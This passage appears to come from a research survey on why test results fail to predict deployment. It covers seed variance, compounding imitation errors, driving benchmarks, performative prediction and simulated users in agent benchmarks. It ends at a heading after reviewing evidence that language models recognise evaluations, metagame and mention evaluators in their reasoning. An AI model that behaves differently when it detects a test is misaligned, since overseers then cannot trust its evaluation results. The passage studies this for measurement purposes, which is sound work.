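"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Distribution shift caused the 56-point drop in average accuracy, and underspecification caused the wider spread. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 models would typically differ by about 11 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do on pixelated ones. The spread depended on how the images were altered, and for changes in brightness the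 standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions from different seeds and tested them on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave probabilities as reliable as each other's on the four familiar camera types, but not on the new one.

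Underspecification is different from a flaw that every model learns from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked suspicious spots before photographing them. Ink predicted cancer in those photographs, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same flaw. With underspecification, another seed may produce a model without the problem, or with a worse one.

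Researchers have recently found differences between seeds in language models too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used the public Pythia models, which include ten training runs that differ only in the seed. The researchers trained each model further on facts about invented people, cities and countries. A model might be taught which city a person lives in and, separately, which country that city is in. The researchers then asked which country the person lives in, using people whose facts the model had not been trained to combine. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. For the worst small model, discouraging changes to its internal representations during the extra training raised accuracy from 22% to between 24% and 29%.

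These models are tiny by current standards, and some evidence suggests that larger models vary less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained from different seeds disagree about the next word. The disagreement shrank early in training, then grew, then slowly shrank again. This second decline was faster in larger models and did not occur in the smallest ones. Models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so a test on ordinary text would understate the differences.

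For robots, the effect of the seed is harder to separate from chance variation between runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm. When the researchers repeated 120 trials with the same trained policy and the same starting position, the outcome changed in 40 of them. In one comparison, four seeds differed no more than expected by chance. The seeds of a policy called SmolVLA did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving. These results show why a comparison of seeds needs repeat tests of each trained model, although they don't concern unfamiliar conditions.

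A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model produced by the same training procedure. A company that retrains its model every month and checks only that the usual score has not fallen could release a version that is much worse on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour the application needs, such as working with a new camera.

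### How one mistake leads to others

In a closed-loop task, a system's own actions help determine its next inputs. Many robots and driving models learn by copying an expert, so their training data contain only the situations the expert got into. If the expert never drifted towards the kerb, the data have no example of steering back from it. A model that drifts there is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data. A chatbot can have the same problem, because its earlier replies become part of the text it continues.

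Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert meets. Then:

extra cost ≤ *T*²*ε*

At each of the *T* steps, the chance of first leaving the expert's path is at most *ε*, and leaving it can cause mistakes on at most *T* steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most *T*²*ε*.

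A better limit holds if *ε* is instead the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as:

extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × *ε*

*u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, *u* is about 1 and the second limit is about *Tε*. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, the first limit is 10 and the second is about 0.1. But if a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car leaves the road, *u* can be as large as 100, which raises the second limit to 10, the same as the first. The two error rates also measure different things, and 0.001 is usually harder to achieve in the situations the policy itself reaches, because they include those caused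 by its mistakes.

Some tasks come close to the quadratic limit. One example is a program that should keep copying the previous symbol, a 0 or a 1, but writes the wrong one with probability 0.001. If someone corrects the previous symbol before each step, the program averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If it copies its own output, one slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip reverses it, and the average is 4.7 mistakes. The 4.7 figure comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences.

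One remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations and lets it run. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the developer adds these examples to the data and retrains. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. However, an expert has to be available throughout, which can be expensive or impossible.

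### Is quadratic growth inevitable?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the common conclusion that simple copying needs far more data for long tasks. They accept that the performance gap between the copy and the expert can grow as *T*²*ε* over *T* steps when the per-step error rate *ε* is fixed. They study how this gap depends on the number of demonstrations, which determines how much error remains after training, and on how much damage that error does. Both the remaining error and the damage have a bad worst case, but under the right conditions the two worst cases cannot happen together. When a policy's mistakes would be spread over many runs, long demonstrations give training many chances to correct them, and when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, only those runs go badly.

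They prove that copying can then keep the probability of any departure during a run below a limit that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. If that probability is 1%, the extra cost is at most 1 for a task of 100 steps and 10 for one of 1,000, so it grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

The result depends on several conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. The expert must always choose the same action in the same situation, and the network must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The same network must also make the decision at every step, so that what it learns at one step helps at the others. Quadratic growth returns if each step has its own policy, and it can return if the expert's choices vary by chance. Under the favourable conditions,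 correcting the policy as it runs has no general advantage over copying, but Foster and colleagues expect it often helps in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out.

Continuous actions cause a separate problem. A learned steering angle will almost always differ at least slightly from the expert's, so the policy counts as choosing a different action at nearly every step. This puts *ε* close to 1, and the limit *T*²*ε* is then not useful because it is larger than the worst possible cost.

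In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some systems, the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than *T*². If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, for example, 0.1 mm would become about 1.4 m after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out without intervention. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections, and the correction that works in one makes errors grow in the other. However a policy that closely imitates the expert responds to errors, it will therefore make them grow in one of the two systems.

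The theorem applies to policies that are smooth and deterministic, apart from simple added noise, and some common robot policies are not. In a test on a system designed to be difficult, ordinary copying of demonstrations built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and action chunking, where the robot carries out four or eight actions before it looks again, improved it further. Doing nothing did better than any of them in the long run because the system settled down by itself. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent errors from building up. Without them, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case if the system is unstable.

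Exponential growth in error is a worst case that a given system may not reach. When Foster and colleagues trained a policy to control a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the share of the expert's reward that the policy lost did not grow with the length of the task. The theory explains how small errors can become large ones, but a developer has to measure whether they do in a particular system.

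### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

The most direct measurements come from driving, because researchers often test the same driving models both ways. NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark, takes a moment from a recorded human drive and scores the model's plan for the next four seconds. The newer version also has the model plan from near where the human driver was four seconds later. Neither version requires the model to continue from where its own plan led.

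Gao and colleagues compared this with three closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, in which the model drives for itself. These are the results for four published models:

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
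| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Between 86% and 95% of the four models' plans succeeded on NAVSIM's own turns, even under a stricter rule than the simulators used. The model with the lowest NAVSIM score has the highest average across the three simulators.

The closed-loop results also vary by simulator. Every model that had a "home" simulator, on which its developers had trained it or reported results, did best there. On average, these models passed 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the others. Part of that gap may exist because developers chose versions by their home scores. These percentages all come from simulation, so they don't measure success rates on real roads.

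The failures partly fit the theory. When Gao and colleagues put the garage model in the human driver's recorded positions at junctions, its planned path strayed more than a metre from the human one in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when it continued from its own positions. On HUGSIM, they started each turn from eight slightly different places, and a model often passed from some and failed from others. The differences in starting position mostly disappeared before the junction. The failures began inside it, where the car's heading drifted by a few degrees and the model corrected it too little.

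To check this, they rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Three models then failed between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was in the direction that model was sensitive to. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. They also took failed turns and rotated each of the model's plans to cancel the car's heading error, and about half of the turns then succeeded. Rotating the plans by the same amount in random directions made only 3 of 71 turns succeed.

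Training on situations the model reached in its own driving helped considerably. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that was not designed for turns at junctions and passed 19% of the turns in AlpaSim. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%. A further stage based on DAgger, which included examples from the model's own driving, raised it to 76%. The gains carried over to the two simulators not used for training. Without those examples, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of the three simulators.

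Creating mistakes artificially was less useful. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a model trained for equally long without them recovered from 14. But it did no better at ordinary turns, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower. The model had learned to correct the pushes partly by relying more on the planned route, which is often inaccurate.

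Improving an open-loop score can make driving worse. Zhu and colleagues further trained a published planner to increase its open-loop score, which rose from 0.698 to 0.809. In closed-loop tests with generated video, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score covers a whole plan, but the car carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. A plan that starts slightly too fast and slows down later may score well overall, but the car keeps repeating the fast beginning and never reaches the slower part. When Zhu and colleagues scored the driving that resulted from this repeated replanning, and rewarded speeds close to those of human drivers, closed-loop success reached 95.2%.

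A plan can also look good but be hard to carry out. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that the car's controller may be unable to accurately follow the points between a plan's start and end. Smoothing those points without moving the endpoint was enough to win a closed-loop driving competition on HUGSIM. Encounters with other traffic can differ too. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that a model came dangerously close to other vehicles far more often when it was driving than in its training data. Further training guided by its own drives raised its driving score by 5.3 points.

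### Can an open-loop score predict closed-loop driving?

The answer depends on how the model is scored. An older method measures the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. This penalises safe alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van when the human went round it. It can also reward a model that just continues the car's present motion. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, once matched the best open-loop results on a standard set of recordings.

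Wang and colleagues compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. For distance from the human path, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods, though the scores they list give −0.14. Lower distance should go with better driving, so a useful measure would have a correlation close to −1. Seven methods are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

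NAVSIM's score, which accounts for collisions, staying on the road and progress, did much better. Its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90 across eight methods. As with the robot policies, a high correlation is easier to get when the methods vary widely in quality, and among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores the correlation was 0.6. A cautious method called SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly carries a heavy penalty. The training data may also have differed between the two benchmarks, so the correlation is better evidence about designs than about individual trained models.

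These results are compatible with the failed turns, because NAVSIM can identify broadly better designs even if its scores greatly overstate how reliably a model will turn at a junction. The link may also be stronger within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell among models that differed only in size and training data, but not across different designs.

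For language models that also process images, scores on open-loop tests correlate moderately with closed-loop driving performance. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared closed-loop driving with three levels of open-loop questions and found rank correlations of 0.66 for recognising what is in the scene, 0.60 for putting that information together, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. A developer can reasonably use open-loop tests to discard weak models quickly, but should choose among the remaining ones by testing them in closed-loop driving.

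### Surroundings that respond to a release

In a driving test, the car's actions affect the situations it encounters during that run. Releasing a system can also change the inputs it receives from all later users. For example, if a bank starts blocking large transfers from new accounts, fraudsters may switch to smaller ones. A related problem is that a chatbot's replies can affect what each user writes next.

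Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it is about. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from releasing model *θ*, and define a quantity for the average error of one model on the data that another produces:

DPR(*θ*, *θ*′) = average error of model *θ*′ on data from *D*(*θ*)

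In shadow mode, the old model makes the decisions while the new one receives the same live requests, so the test measures DPR(old, new). After release, the result will be DPR(new, new). The two are equal only if changing the model does not change the data, or changes them in ways that do not affect the error.

Retraining on recent data does not necessarily lead to the best outcome. Suppose a bank has two fraud models. Model F is lenient, and model G is strict. G stops more honest customers by mistake, but it also discourages fraudsters from trying. These are invented error rates:

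| Model in use | Error of F on the resulting data | Error of G on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| F | 6% | 8% |
| G | 3% | 4% |

While the bank uses G, F has the lower error on current data, at 3% against G's 4%. If the bank switches to F, fraudsters return and F's error rises to 6%. The bank would then see no reason to switch back, because G's error on the new data would be 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like F performatively stable, because it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. G is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error when in use. A bank that always chose the model with the lower error on current data would end up with F.

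*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the same mathematics covers deliberate attacks, where people change an input slightly to get a different result. A simulator can include such reactions only if its designers know how *D* depends on the model, and before release they usually have to guess.

Measuring the effect afterwards is also difficult, because other causes of a gap appear at the same time. For example, returns on a published trading strategy can fall because traders copy it and use up its profit, but Falck and colleagues attributed most of the fall after publication to overfitting.

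## Can simulated users stand in for real people?

When people react to a system, a simulator has to reproduce their reactions as well as their requests. Developers of chatbots and other agents usually use a language model to simulate the user. When several studies replaced these simulated users with real people, the agents usually did worse. The size of the drop depended on who the people were and which model had simulated them.

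### How τ-bench works

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task has a written instruction that only the simulated user receives. In one, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, Davis prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes Davis as in debt, sad and very brief.

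A language model turns this into messages, one at a time. The agent under test has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing its database, but it can find out what Davis wants only through the conversation. When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct result. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so the agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64.

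This check works because each instruction allows only one correct outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes. They concede that an agent may pass without doing the task properly. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's rules but still passes, because the database ends up the same.

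### Replacing the simulated customer

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 US residents produced three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The User-Sim Index measures how closely each model resembled the participants. It is the average of six scores, each out of 100. The "people" column below compares separate groups of participants with each other, so it shows roughly the best score a simulator could be expected to reach.

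| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions and challenges | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, blame and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
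| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Evaluation | Users' ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. UserLM-8B is a small model trained specially to imitate users.

Each of the first four components averages several measurements. If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is:

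score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, against 15.3% of people's, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

To measure outcome calibration, the researchers first calculate the expected calibration error. They sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between simulated and human success rates in each group, and average these differences, giving more weight to larger groups. The outcome calibration component is 100 minus this error in percentage points.

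A model can rank high on the index and still produce unrealistic success rates. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth out of 31, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th, yet its error was only 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. Calibration error is therefore the better measure for a developer who wants to predict a success rate, while the index is useful for judging how natural the conversation is.

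### How simulated customers make the task easier

Simulated customers tended to be wordy, cooperative and slow to object. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

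In another task the agent found the wrong flight booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. The index measures such reactions only roughly, because it counts certain words and phrases in all messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent. Unnaturally polite customers may also help an agent recognise that it is in a test.

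The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people, but the largest rise, from 63.6% to 77.8%, is not typical. For half of the simulators, the calibration error was about 12 points or less. The overall difference in success can be no larger than the calibration error, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure but not in the calibration error.

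The agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following, not their realism. For instance, UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Language models also rated the agent more favorably than the participants did. After reading the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated it higher on human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale, though slightly lower on task completion.

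### Who the people are

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 retail tasks to compare groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. Each person was given four tasks. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. When GPT-4o also played the customer, the agent's average success rate was 50%.

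| Participants | Agent's success with them | Difference from simulation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | −3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | −6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | −6.3 points | 17.6 points |

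The simulation was almost exactly right on average for one group of Americans and nearly 11 points too optimistic for the other. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the recruited groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

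Which model simulated the users mattered almost as much as dialect, changing the agent's score by nearly nine points on the full set of retail tasks.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated their agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The studies mostly agree on average success, because Seshadri and colleagues' agent also did about five points worse with US participants than in simulation.

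The two studies disagree about hard tasks partly because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks using only five simulated runs each. Zhou and colleagues used the average success over all 31 simulators, which chance affects much less. With GPT-4o as the customer, Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 9.6 points, while Seshadri and colleagues found 15.1 for US participants. The studies also used different agents, tasks and participants, so sorting may not explain the whole difference.

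Together, the studies are good evidence that agents usually perform somewhat better with simulated customers than with real people. There is much weaker evidence that simulated customers make the hardest tasks harder.

### When the user makes the final decision

In τ-bench, the agent carries out the request once it knows what the customer wants, but a person who asks a chatbot about symptoms also has to understand the answer and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK and ten invented medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

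The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any other source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered the questions | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
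| Simulated patient with a language model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a language model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better than the people with chatbots at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do. The models were from 2024, so newer ones might well score higher.

Simulated patients, like real people, named fewer conditions than the models did alone, so simulation revealed part of the problem. But it didn't show which scenarios would cause trouble. Across the ten scenarios, a 10-point higher score with simulated patients on choosing a course of action was associated with a score only two or three points higher with people. On naming conditions, it was associated with no improvement. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose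 a wrong one.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two steps. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, much less often than when they worked alone, and participants then often left that condition out of their answers. A language model playing the patient is probably better at both steps, because it can copy symptoms from the scenario and rarely overlooks a line in a long reply.

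### Role-players are not customers either

People acting out a written task behave differently from people with a problem of their own, and this could make the scores from conversations with human participants too low. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 28 of the failures with people and 18 of those with simulated customers. If a participant forgets to ask for the cheapest lamp, the conversation fails the database check, although a real customer's decision to buy a more expensive lamp would not be a failure. This may be one reason why Zhou and colleagues' participants rated so many of the automatic failures as successes.

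Real customers could also be harder to serve than role-players. They may not know what they want, and they lose real money if the agent gets it wrong. In the health study, participants had a clear description of their symptoms, which a sick person does not have. None of these studies measures how much the two effects offset each other. DoorDash's comparison used real customers, but escalation rates do not show whether the chatbot solved their problems.

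### Can better simulators close the gap?

The easiest way to make simulated users more realistic is to change their instructions, but this has worked poorly. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share of messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking for less politeness reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city helped for India but made things worse for Kenya.

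*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit for simulated users of a search assistant. The simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Giving the model instructions and examples of real messages did not fix this. A classifier still scored at least 0.85 at telling real sessions from simulated ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Changing the model's weights closed the gap between simulated and real users.

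Training on human conversations is therefore more promising. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes user models trained this way that make assistants appear to perform worse, and attributes this to the models' realism. Zhou and colleagues' results with UserLM-8B are a reason for caution, because an agent can also do badly when the simulated user is confused.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge model cannot tell its reply from the real user's. The method also beat its rivals when people did the judging. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator against a smaller network that is repeatedly retrained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. To check *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, two graduate students rated how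 human the messages seemed. These tests measure how human a conversation seems, but they don't show whether an agent would succeed as often with real people as with simulated ones.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared success rates in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they wrote each message. They also rewarded it for 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements partway through. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

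Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their 63.6% success rate with people is the figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the agents differed, that could explain some of the apparent inflation, and the close match for MIMESIS could be partly luck. Phan and colleagues also report that agents trained with MIMESIS did better with nine other simulated users, but this shows only that the training carries over to other simulators.

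### Does the ranking survive?

Even if simulated users inflate scores, they may still rank agents correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They used 351 sessions in which real users, not role-players, had asked agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulators took over after the users' opening requests and worked with nine agents.

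A judge model labelled each reaction. Acceptance and ending the session counted in the agent's favour, and corrections and rejections counted against it. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The best simulator reached 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so it put about six pairs in the wrong order. This score may be too high, because the same judge model labelled the real and simulated reactions, and any bias it has would affect both rankings.

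More human-like behaviour did not guarantee a better ranking. The simulator whose overall behaviour was closest to real users' reached a ranking agreement of only 0.44, with about ten pairs in the wrong order. MIMESIS came last of the six on ranking agreement and on keeping to each user's goals, requirements and manner. It received only the agent's text, which may have made it harder to judge a finished product.

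One pair of conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A user had asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another supplied only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Common measures of realism can miss this fault. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to favour one agent, the measures from three earlier studies did not detect it. Telling simulated users to approve broken work raised the combined scores from those studies. The team's own measures of overall behaviour could also mislead. Cutting conversations short made simulated users look more realistic, because they otherwise sent more messages than real users.

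Zhou and colleagues, in the τ-bench study, recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. With 100 human conversations per agent and success rates near 64%, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 13 points, so the check could confirm a wide lead, but confirming a narrow one would take more conversations.

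## Do language models act differently when they recognise a test?

Simulated customers write longer and more polite messages than real ones, and a language model can notice these differences. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves in live use.

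Evidence that a language model can recognise a test does not show that it acts differently in one. A model may tell tests from live use when asked, yet not make that distinction while working on a task. It may also say that a task looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, each of which needs to be measured separately.

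### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell a test from live use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models of the time answered well above chance.

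OpenAI has since compared tests with real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that takes a real conversation, cuts it off after a user message, and has a model write the next reply. They collected GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations, in these replays and in traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript.

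This detector labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It identified private tests as easily as public ones, so familiarity with published benchmarks cannot fully explain the results.

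Many of the real conversations that the detector flagged came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Because nearly all live traffic is real, even a 5% error rate would make most flags false. If one live conversation in 1,000 were a test, a detector with these error rates would flag about 55 of the 1,000, and only one of those would be the test.

Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested can overstate how often it recognised the test, because the question suggests there may have been one and the model reads a finished transcript that it did not have while working. The result also depends on how the tester asks. For the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Donnelly and colleagues report that the model identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*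 gives 80%, up from 72%. Both cite Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, so they probably describe different ways of asking.

### Waiting for the model to mention it

Most recent models write out reasoning before they answer. A second model can search this text for remarks about being in a test, which avoids suggesting the idea to the first model. Williams and colleagues used this method on GPT-5.2. They also searched for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities.

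| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, when asked, says "test" | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Alignment tests check for behaviour such as deception and cheating. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so remarks about an alignment test appeared in at most about 0.05% of replays. This is good evidence that using real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test.

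However, the comparison was easy in two respects. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a developer testing an unreleased model has to start from an older model's conversations. Each replay also covered only one reply, which leaves little room for inconsistencies in the simulated surroundings.

Newer models often mention tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The 96% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes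 any runs in which the model decided that the situation was real. Without a matching figure from live use, it also doesn't show how well the model distinguishes tests from real situations.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without saying so. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, although it was better at identifying tests when asked. The drop alone therefore does not show that the tests had become more convincing. Summaries of a model's reasoning, which are often all that outsiders receive, can omit further signs of recognition. *Value Leakage* (2026) found more evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning than in the summaries.

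A model may recognise a test without writing down that it has done so. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Noticing that a question looks like an exam question is surely easier than solving problems of that kind.

### Looking for unspoken recognition

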